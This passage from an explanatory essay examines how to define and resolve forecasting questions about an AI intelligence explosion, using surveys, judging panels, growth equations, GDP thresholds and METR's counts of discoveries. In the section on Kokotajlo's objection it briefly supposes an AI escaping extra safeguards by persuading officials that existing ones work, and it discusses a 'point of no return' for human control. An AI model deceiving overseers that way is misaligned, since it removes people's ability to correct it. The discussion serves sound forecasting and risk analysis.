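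Experts can be wrong even about their own field. In 2023, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Patel points out that AI had solved one of the prize problems by November 2026, about three years after the survey.

A survey about the past would be more useful, because respondents would be reporting something they had lived through. AI Impacts asked researchers whether their area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, and most said it had. But someone who started in 2003 and someone who started in 2021 were comparing different periods. A better survey would name both periods and ask by what factor the pace of progress changed between them.

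Even then, many respondents could not see the evidence. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. A professor surveyed in 2029 might be judging an explosion by products a year behind it. Who replies also matters. Only 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 survey, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined because of how the questions were framed. AI Impacts replies that its invitation does not mention risk and that 95% of those who start the survey finish it. That is a good defence against the charge that sceptics drop out midway, but the views of the 85% who did not take part are still unknown.

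### Experts as judges

Unlike survey respondents, members of a judging panel examine evidence against written criteria, and their verdict settles the question. Metaculus calls such a panel a resolution council, which can have one or more members. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, it uses councils for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, to make an unclear outcome less likely. Each question lists its council's members, who choose the answer that best fits the criteria. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may appoint a replacement.

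A council is useful when no public source will publish the required figure, as with effective compute. It does not repair a vague question.

Metaculus has two ways to close a question without an answer. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question does not say how to treat them. It scores nobody in either case. One ambiguous question was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. They probably did in February, but there was no clear evidence. Metaculus could not leave the question open for the rest of the year because only Yes and Ambiguous were still possible, which would have given forecasters an incentive to bid up Yes. A question on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition failed because researchers define ignition in different ways. Metaculus would now annul it.

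Both failures could easily affect a question about an intelligence explosion. A company might speed up sharply and publish nothing, or everyone might agree on the figures but disagree on whether they amount to an explosion. A question can also fail because there is no practical way to resolve it as No. Metaculus had to annul a question on whether any prediction market would cost its users at least $1 million through hacking, scams or similar means, because a news report could prove that this had happened, but ruling it out would have taken an enormous amount of research. Its policy is to annul such questions even if the event occurs, so that forecasters do not learn to favour Yes. "Will an intelligence explosion begin inside any AI company before 2030?" has the same fault.

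Annulment also changes what a forecast means. Suppose a forecaster gives an explosion a 30% chance, and thinks the evidence would be conclusive half the time if an explosion happened and 90% of the time if it didn't. The chance of a proven explosion is then 15%, and the chance of a proven absence is 63%. If the resolver annuls every unclear case, the right forecast is 15 / (15 + 63), or about 19%. If unclear cases resolve to No, it is 15%. A reader who takes either number as the chance of an explosion will underestimate the forecaster's 30% by a third or more.

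An expert panel's verdict can also have financial consequences. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, the companies named no panel members and gave no test for AGI.

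This arrangement protects Microsoft from a premature claim by OpenAI, which had a financial reason to make one. It is less useful to forecasters because the panel has nothing to verify unless OpenAI declares AGI. A question that relied on the panel could clearly resolve Yes if the panel confirmed a declaration, but the panel's silence would be poor grounds for resolving No, since AGI could have arrived without a declaration.

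### Scoring forecasters without an outcome

If no panel can reach a verdict, researchers can still score forecasters against one another. In one method, reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group of skilled people, so the scores are available at once. If that group is careful and well informed, the best guess at its median should be close to the best guess at the truth.

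The method's weakness is that it rewards forecasters for predicting the group's answer. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between a forecaster's answer and the group's median. An engineer at an AI company privately thinks the chance of an explosion is 60% but expects the group's median to be 10%. If the engineer is right about the group, an honest answer receives a penalty of (0.6 − 0.1)², or 0.25, and an answer of 10% receives none. The engineer does best by hiding what may be the most valuable information anyone has. The method also doesn't penalize an error that everyone shares.

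The alternative is to judge forecasters on related questions that do resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys specialists and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts, made in late 2025, for a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute plans to identify the people who did best on such questions and see what they believe about other questions. However, one result is weak evidence. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems out of fifteen, three of which earlier models had already solved between them.

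Track records do not yet show whether experts or superforecasters are more trustworthy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That result gives no reason to prefer the experts' 20% in the METR pilot to the superforecasters' 8%. The institute also lists how short-run accuracy relates to medium-run accuracy as an open question in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

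### Rules for a panel

The drafter should name the panel's members before the question opens, along with substitutes, because some members may no longer be willing to serve when a question about 2030 comes due. An odd number of members avoids ties. The employees of AI companies whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. If the panel came from only one of these groups, people could easily guess its verdict and dismiss it. A panel of seven might include two academics, two former company researchers, two people who measure AI for a living and one experienced question resolver.

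Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, since the people who know most about a company's progress usually own shares in it. Current employees and shareholders can give evidence without having a vote. No panel member should bet on the question or advise anyone who does. Researchers change jobs often, so members should declare their interests again just before they vote.

The rules must also state how sure the panel has to be. Before any discussion, each member could privately write down a probability that the criteria were met, and the median would decide the outcome. If seven members wrote 45%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 75%, 85% and 90%, the median would be 70%. The forecast would resolve Yes if the standard were "more likely than not", but not if it were 80%. For a claim as large as an intelligence explosion, 80% seems reasonable, but forecasters need to know the standard in advance.

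A panel needs separate deadlines for the event, the evidence and the verdict. If the event window closes on 31 December 2029, the panel might accept evidence published by 30 June 2030 and vote by 30 September. Metaculus sometimes re-resolves a question when the first answer was wrong on the information available at the time. That would not cover records a company first released in 2032. A drafter who wants records released that late to count must say so, and accept that no verdict is final until then.

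Finally, the question's default resolution should depend on why the panel did not vote Yes. If the panel meets and the evidence falls short of the standard, the question should resolve to No. If the panel never meets, or too few members remain to vote, the question should be annulled, because nobody has examined the evidence.

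## Growth models and the shape of the curve

A panel needs a written definition to apply, and economists offer a quantitative one. In their models, an intelligence explosion is a curve with a particular shape. A forecaster could write a question about whether AI progress has taken that shape, but the equations are more useful for choosing the numbers in a question than for settling the answer.

### The growth equation

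Most analyses adapt a model that economists developed to explain technological progress in whole economies. The version in Chan and colleagues is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, the total work of human and AI researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly progress responds to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed workforce can keep software growing at the same percentage rate forever, but if it is positive, keeping up that rate takes more and more labour.

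While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the software becomes more capable instead, Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour still grows in proportion, though they acknowledge that this is questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting this into the equation gives:

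dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Here c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β), which increases with A only if λ is greater than β. Since r, the returns to research effort, equals λ/β, this means r must be above 1. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant.

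*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates λ and β for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues work through an example with the averages, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. After full automation, the first doubling would take 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. All nine would take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

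Progress would reach the tenfold pace only at the end of the 17 months. Over the whole period, software would double nine times instead of a little under four, an average acceleration factor of about 2.4. Over the first twelve months, the average would be only 1.4. A question that required a threefold average acceleration over the 17 months would therefore resolve No, even though progress was ten times as fast by the end.

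### How uncertain r is

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so progress might fade instead of accelerating.

The speed depends on the difference between λ and β, so even an exact value of r would not determine it. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate work, but the example uses 1.40. With λ at 1 and the same r, β would be about 0.72, and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

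The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the designers of language models took residual connections, a way of linking the layers of a network, from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025, which gives an r of about 0.96 for language models, half the estimate based on papers. But this measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

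Chan and colleagues describe further possible biases, in both directions, in estimates of r. Past software progress happened while companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, r could be lower than historical estimates. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true value could be higher. Existing estimates also measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently trained models run.

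The biggest adjustment is for the computing power needed for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that experimental compute accounts for about two-thirds of the response of research output to its inputs. If that compute stays fixed and labour can only partly replace it, only a third of r remains, and all their estimates fall below 1. If research cannot grow at all without more experiments, progress depends on the supply of compute, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence for such a bottleneck as mixed. The bottleneck would prevent a software-driven explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs.

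The newest estimates separate two kinds of improvement that A combines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI cannot do eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

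Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The outcome depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so 49% is not an overall probability.

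"r above 1" would be a poor definition of an explosion, because growth could meet it years before anyone could detect the acceleration. If r were 1.07 in Chan and colleagues' equation, with β unchanged, progress would meet the definition from the first day but take about seven years to become ten times faster. By then software would have to become roughly a hundred trillion times better, which is 47 doublings, and it might well reach some limit first.

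### Why the length of the loop matters

If the doublings in the 17-month example continued forever, their lengths would add up to 18.75 months. So under the equation, software would become infinitely good less than two months after it reaches the tenfold pace, and the curve would approach a vertical line, or asymptote. Forecasters who use such equations expect them to stop being accurate before that point.

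A curve can also grow faster than any exponential without a vertical asymptote, as the Oxford researcher Toby Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The table compares four shapes by how long A takes to double.

| Shape | Rule | Length of each doubling | Asymptote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | Constant | No |
| One-off speed-up | The same curve, run ten times as fast | Falls to a tenth, then constant | No |
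| Double exponential | dA/dt = kA log A | Shrinks roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | No |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA^1.39 | 76% of the one before | Yes |

The last two differ in how the lengths of their doublings add up. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number, so the doublings never all fit into a limited time. The sum 1 + 0.76 + 0.76² and so on never passes 4.2, so they do all fit.

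The double exponential is a rare case in these equations, but it becomes much more likely once the model includes the time that improvement takes. The equations treat feedback as instantaneous, whereas an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the time for one such loop the generation time. If every loop takes three months, a company completes four a year. Each loop brings a finite improvement, so progress can be faster than exponential but can never become infinite.

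An asymptote requires the loops to shorten towards zero, fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers whose work doubles the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. When loops shorten this quickly, even adding the same small amount in each loop produces an asymptote.

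Ord thinks it very unlikely that loops can become arbitrarily short. Training runs can now take three months or more, but in the 17-month example every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. To keep that pace, companies would need bigger gains from each run, shorter runs, or ways to improve a model without retraining it. Chan and colleagues mention the last two as possible workarounds but say it is unclear how far they can go.

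Adding researchers or chips may not speed up AI research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. More chips allow a laboratory to run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes time, and a million AI researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work.

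Better tools can let more researchers work in parallel, and Trammell argues that the result of automation depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research labour, the standard prediction holds. If they improve more slowly than labour grows but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Hardly anyone has tried to measure which case applies to AI.

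If loops can shorten only to a certain point, and each produces the same percentage gain, Ord expects an explosion to have four phases. Growth would start as an exponential driven by human researchers. It would accelerate while AI shortened the loops, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as software approached some limit. The growth rate would rise only in the second phase, although progress would be fastest around the start of the third.

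### Acceleration without outside inputs

Cunningham and colleagues give an exact condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. With those inputs fixed, a 1% improvement in algorithms must raise the speed of further improvement by more than 1%. After full automation, the increase in the growth equation is (1 + λ − β)%, which is above 1% exactly when r is above 1. The condition can also be met before full automation, so self-sustaining acceleration could begin while people still do much of the research.

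This is the theoretical definition closest to Good's original idea, in which each machine's ability to design the next one drives the explosion. It excludes progress that comes only from buying chips or hiring people, and it does not require growth to become infinite. An acceleration can also meet the condition for a while and later fail it.

The inputs that the definition holds fixed are growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Measured progress includes the effect of this growth, so a resolver would have to estimate how fast AI would have improved without it.

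Changing a single input can reverse the conclusion of such an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold of a 15% gain in research productivity per point on Epoch's index. They assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, based on a study of the main stage of training. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%. This is below their 9% estimate of the actual gain, so self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. The 9% figure is also uncertain, because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.

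### Why a question should not resolve on the curve

A forecast that requires an asymptote can never resolve Yes, because no one will observe an infinite quantity. Tadepalli's definition has a similar problem because it requires the growth rate to keep rising as the technology level goes to infinity. This condition distinguishes an explosion from a temporary speed-up when applied to the equations, but no record that a resolver could examine would show whether it was met.

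Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about the curve's equation, so asking only whether the curve is heading for one would not help. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third might look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the curve would never reach an asymptote.

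The 17-month example shows how long two such curves can stay nearly identical. In the first three quarters after full automation, software would double 0.64, 0.77 and 0.98 times. A curve without an asymptote, whose growth rate rises by a constant amount each quarter, can produce 0.62, 0.79 and 0.97 doublings. These figures differ by at most about 3%, while current estimates of yearly software progress differ more than threefold. In the fifth quarter, the first curve would produce 2.1 doublings and the second 1.3. By then the first would be less than four months from its asymptote, so the evidence that distinguishes the curves would come too late to be a useful warning.

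The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds of winning. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, which means the underlying measure has grown roughly exponentially. Whether the programs' progress was "faster than exponential" could therefore have opposite answers on the two measures.

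Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, although its accuracy has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, has a similar weakness. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses, but the system might still be bad at learning or creative work.

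A question about the curve's shape could also miss the event people care about. If AI made research ten times as fast and it stayed that fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. That would count as compressing years into months, but the new curve would have the same shape as the old one.

A forecast that resolved on r would depend on an estimate instead of an event, so the forecaster could end up predicting economists' choice of method. The same economists could publish a value of 1.3 one year and 0.9 the next because they had found a better way to count researchers, even though nothing about AI had changed.

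### What theory does fix

A drafter can still use theory to judge how long an acceleration should last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of development than others, which could cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and progress then slows again unless AI can also improve the other process. During the spurt, progress could look like the start of an explosion.

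To exclude spurts of this kind, the faster pace has to last through several loops of improvement. If a new model takes about three months to train, a three-month window might capture only one lucky run, while a twelve-month window would cover about four runs. If loops get shorter, twelve months will include more of them, which makes the test stronger.

The equations also imply that an acceleration should compound when r is above 1 and nothing else gets in the way, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In the 17-month example, the second half of the period contains about three times as many doublings as the first. This pattern would not appear if progress jumped once and then held a steady pace, or if an explosion had already reached its shortest possible loop. Compounding is therefore better as a separate question than as a condition that every explosion must meet. The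 main question can be whether a certain amount of progress occurs within a certain time.

The deadline has to allow for a delay after automation. If AI took over all research on 1 July 2029 and progress followed the example, the tenfold pace would begin around the end of November 2030, 17 months later. Measuring a full year at that pace would then require a deadline no earlier than the end of November 2031. The example shows that "AI research is fully automated by 2030" and "an intelligence explosion happens by 2030" can resolve differently even if r is well above 1, though the 17-month delay is not a reliable prediction.

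The question should resolve Yes if progress reached the required pace at any time before the deadline, even if it is no longer accelerating by then. Every real growth process ends, so AI progress might accelerate sharply in 2028 and level off in 2029. A question that required progress to still be accelerating at the end of 2030 would then resolve No even though an intelligence explosion had happened.

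## Economic output and counts of discoveries

If AI research sped up enough, the effects should eventually reach beyond the laboratories. Statistical agencies measure the world's economic output every year, and mathematicians and security researchers keep public records of the problems they solve and the flaws they find. A forecaster can use these records even if no AI company publishes anything.

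### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Paul Christiano proposed the best-known measurable definition of takeoff in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

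The two views differ about the years just before the extreme growth. On the slow view, somewhat weaker AI arrives first and is already valuable enough to produce growth of perhaps 50% a year. On the fast view, growth could stay near 3% until it jumps. Here are three imaginary paths:

| Path | Growth in years 1 to 4 | Total over the four years | Growth in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10%, 15%, 20%, 35% | 105% | 100% |
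| Fast | 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 13% | 100% |
| Borderline | 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% | 80% | 100% |

Whether the borderline path counts as a fast or slow takeoff depends on how the resolver treats overlapping periods. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) requires the slower doubling to finish before the faster one begins, which makes this takeoff fast. A looser reading would require only that the slower doubling finish before the faster one finishes. If growth is even within each year, output at the end of February in year 5 is already double its level four years earlier, ten months before the one-year doubling is complete, so the looser reading makes the takeoff slow. A resolver with only calendar-year figures could not check a period that runs from March to February.

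AI Impacts applied the stricter rule to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found only two apparent cases of a fast takeoff, both before 3000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this definition. These two cases are weak precedents because the oldest estimates are sparse and AI Impacts warned in May 2020 that the spreadsheet used for the search was temporarily wrong.

Forecasters can stake their reputations on predictions that use the definition in Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which is due to resolve in 2050. In October 2025 it stood at 57%, with 222 forecasters. WilliamKiely's simpler question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), asks only whether a four-year doubling will happen before 2050. It stood at 43%, with 92 forecasters.

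These figures look inconsistent, because a four-year doubling can't be more likely to come first than to happen at all. One explanation is that people answering the first question assume output will double within a year at some point, and forecast only which doubling will come first. The chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 would then be 57% of 43%, or about 25%, and the chance of a fast one about 18%. Christiano's definition doesn't cover a world where neither doubling happens, so a question based on it needs a rule for that case.

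### Growth of 30% in a year

The other common threshold is economic growth of 30% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses it to define "explosive growth" and examines whether this might happen by 2100. This rate is ten times the average since 1900, according to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), and would double the economy every two to three years.

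An economy can meet one threshold without meeting the other. Four years of 19% growth would double output without reaching 30% in any year, and a single year of 30% growth among ordinary years would not double output in four years.

Question-writers often require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes rebounds. If a war cut output from 100 to 75 and it recovered to 100 in a year, output would have grown 33% without passing its old peak. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) was January 2055. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that it will not happen by 2043, and in December 2024 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product* gave him an 84% chance of winning.

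World GDP growth might stay below 30% a year even after human-level AI arrives, so failure to reach that threshold would be poor evidence that AI research had not exploded. Forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance that growth would reach 30% in at least one of the fifteen years after human-level AI arrived, and therefore a 42% chance that it would not.

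### How steady progress can look sudden

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it hardly affects the total until shortly before it dominates. Output could then jump even though AI had improved steadily for years.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from equaling human output to three times as much, because the total then rises from two to four times human output. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 of its level at the start, so AI growth alone nearly doubled the total over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output pushes the increase past a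 doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from an eighth of human output to ten eighths. Over the previous four years, AI and ordinary growth together would have added only about 27%, so the takeoff is fast. AI output grows at a constant percentage rate in both cases, so whether a takeoff counts as fast under this definition depends on how high that rate is, even if it never rises.

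Christiano expected real economies to be slower than the model, partly because people and AI would still need each other and because computers take time to build. But he raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30% to 40–50%, mostly on paths close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also expected some measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how they value AI research. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost. If a company got ten times as much research from the same budget, recorded output would not rise until the company sold something as a result.

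### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was the contact for the AI Impacts search and later led *AI 2027*, makes a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from better AI, but they might require different AI abilities and follow after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them to coincide.

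Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could easily come before growth in world output accelerates. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day to run an AI that would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Governments might keep their best systems off the market. New products need factories, testing and customers, but an AI might avoid extra safeguards just by persuading officials that the existing ones were working. As a precedent, he points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

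Output also doesn't measure most of what Kokotajlo wants to know about takeoff. He would call a takeoff slower the more of these conditions it meets: smaller failures give warning, AI systems are varied, people are worried, several projects share the lead, and the world has become strange. He acknowledges that this is not precise enough to resolve a question. For example, a clairvoyant could not say whether a takeoff with many warnings but only one leading company was slow.

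Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies. Output figures are also public, agencies compile them under shared accounting rules, and outsiders can compare the estimates. An AI company can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but it would struggle to fake a third of the world economy. Output is therefore a good basis for a question about the economy, but the objection about timing remains, because output changes only after the AI progress that causes the change.

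In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson avoided the delay by measuring the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This measure doesn't require businesses to have adopted the AI. But no statistical agency tracks what AI could readily automate, so it lacks the public record that made output an attractive measure.

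### Revisions and upheaval

Agencies revise output figures as fuller data arrive. If the first estimate showed output rising from 100 to 201 over four years and a revision lowered the second figure to 198, the data would no longer show a doubling. The drafter therefore has to name the release that will settle the forecast. One question on Manifold about growth in 2025 uses the first *World Economic Outlook* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes in 2026 with the "final" figure. The word "first" fixes the release, but "final" could lead to a dispute because the IMF can revise the figure later.

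If a forecast names several sources, they may disagree about whether it came true. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* accepts figures from the World Bank, the IMF or the United Nations. These bodies do not all weight countries in the same way, so one might report growth of 31% and another 28%.

Adjusting for prices would be harder still during an explosion. Suppose people spend half their income on things AI can make and half on things it cannot. An agency treats these purchases as a fixed basket and measures output by how many baskets the world's income, which stays the same, can buy. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% as much as before and measured output rises by 82%. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, a vastly larger change, measured output still rises by just under 100%. An agency that updated its basket as spending changed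 would get a different answer.

War or political collapse could also stop agencies from publishing at all. A physical measure avoids the problem of prices. For example, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked whether world energy use would double or halve within a year. But energy use may respond even later than output. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected energy use to first exceed that of every earlier year by 30% in 2073, eighteen years after they expected output to do the same.

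### METR's count of discoveries

A discovery can appear in public records before anyone makes money from it, so counts of discoveries might reveal an acceleration sooner than economic output does. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) gathers historical series from security, mathematics and algorithms. METR looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might become visible. It counted all discoveries, whether or not AI was credited, because the total reflects practical usefulness and includes both what AI finds by itself and what people find with its help. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

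The sharpest change was in security vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers could exploit. The pace in the table compares the number disclosed so far in 2026, scaled up to a full year, with the total for 2025.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
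| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The increase is real, but it doesn't measure how much better AI has become at finding flaws, because companies have also spent far more on looking for them. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Counts of more serious flaws generally accelerated less, and of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. The security company VulnCheck found that disclosures rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of flaws known to have been exploited rose only 10%. That gap may narrow, since exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years.

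METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it was harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but a paper need not contain an important result. Lists of open problems are a better test of importance, though most contain too few solutions to show a trend. For example, mathematicians solved 13 problems on Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months or so after Green's last revision, people and AI systems solved two more and half of a third. Even if the half counts as a whole, the chance of at least three solutions in eight months at the old rate is about 13%.

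The list of problems posed by Paul Erdős is much longer and shows a clearer rise, but its dates are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, which the site's maintainer had advised against. The resulting series also sped up in 2024, and METR could not explain why.

METR found no clear acceleration in its seven series on algorithms. The series most relevant to AI research tracks a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on given hardware. Five of the improvements were credited to AI and accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. The record time barely changed from January to August 2025 and then began to fall regularly, but METR could not tell whether unacknowledged use of AI was responsible. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013.

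Some of the other series could hardly have shown a change by August. For example, the optimisation company Gurobi releases one major version a year, and its latest figure was from 2025. METR was still surprised by the overall result, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

Secrecy may explain part of the puzzle. A company that finds a faster way to train models has a commercial reason to keep it private, whereas someone who finds a flaw in Firefox usually reports it, so the public record is least complete for the discoveries that would drive an intelligence explosion. METR also suggests that AI may be better at some kinds of discovery, or that some series have better data.

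Counts also favour problems whose answers are easy to check. Most work in physics, chemistry and biology has no single score, and researchers judge it by argument. A list can also run out. If AI solved every remaining problem on Green's list in 2027, the count for 2028 would be zero, even if mathematics were advancing faster than ever.

### What a resolver would learn, and when

A drafter could write a clear question from either kind of record. A question about discoveries might be "Will Mozilla disclose at least 630 Firefox vulnerabilities in 2027?", where 630 is three times the 2025 figure. A Yes would show that people and AI were finding more flaws, but not that AI research had sped up.

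A question about output might be "Will the IMF's first *World Economic Outlook* of 2033 show world output in any year from 2027 to 2032 at least 30% above its previous peak?" A Yes would be strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy because, as Kokotajlo argues, little else could speed up growth so much within a couple of decades. But it would not show that AI had accelerated its own development, since steady progress could produce the same growth once it made robots cheaper than workers.

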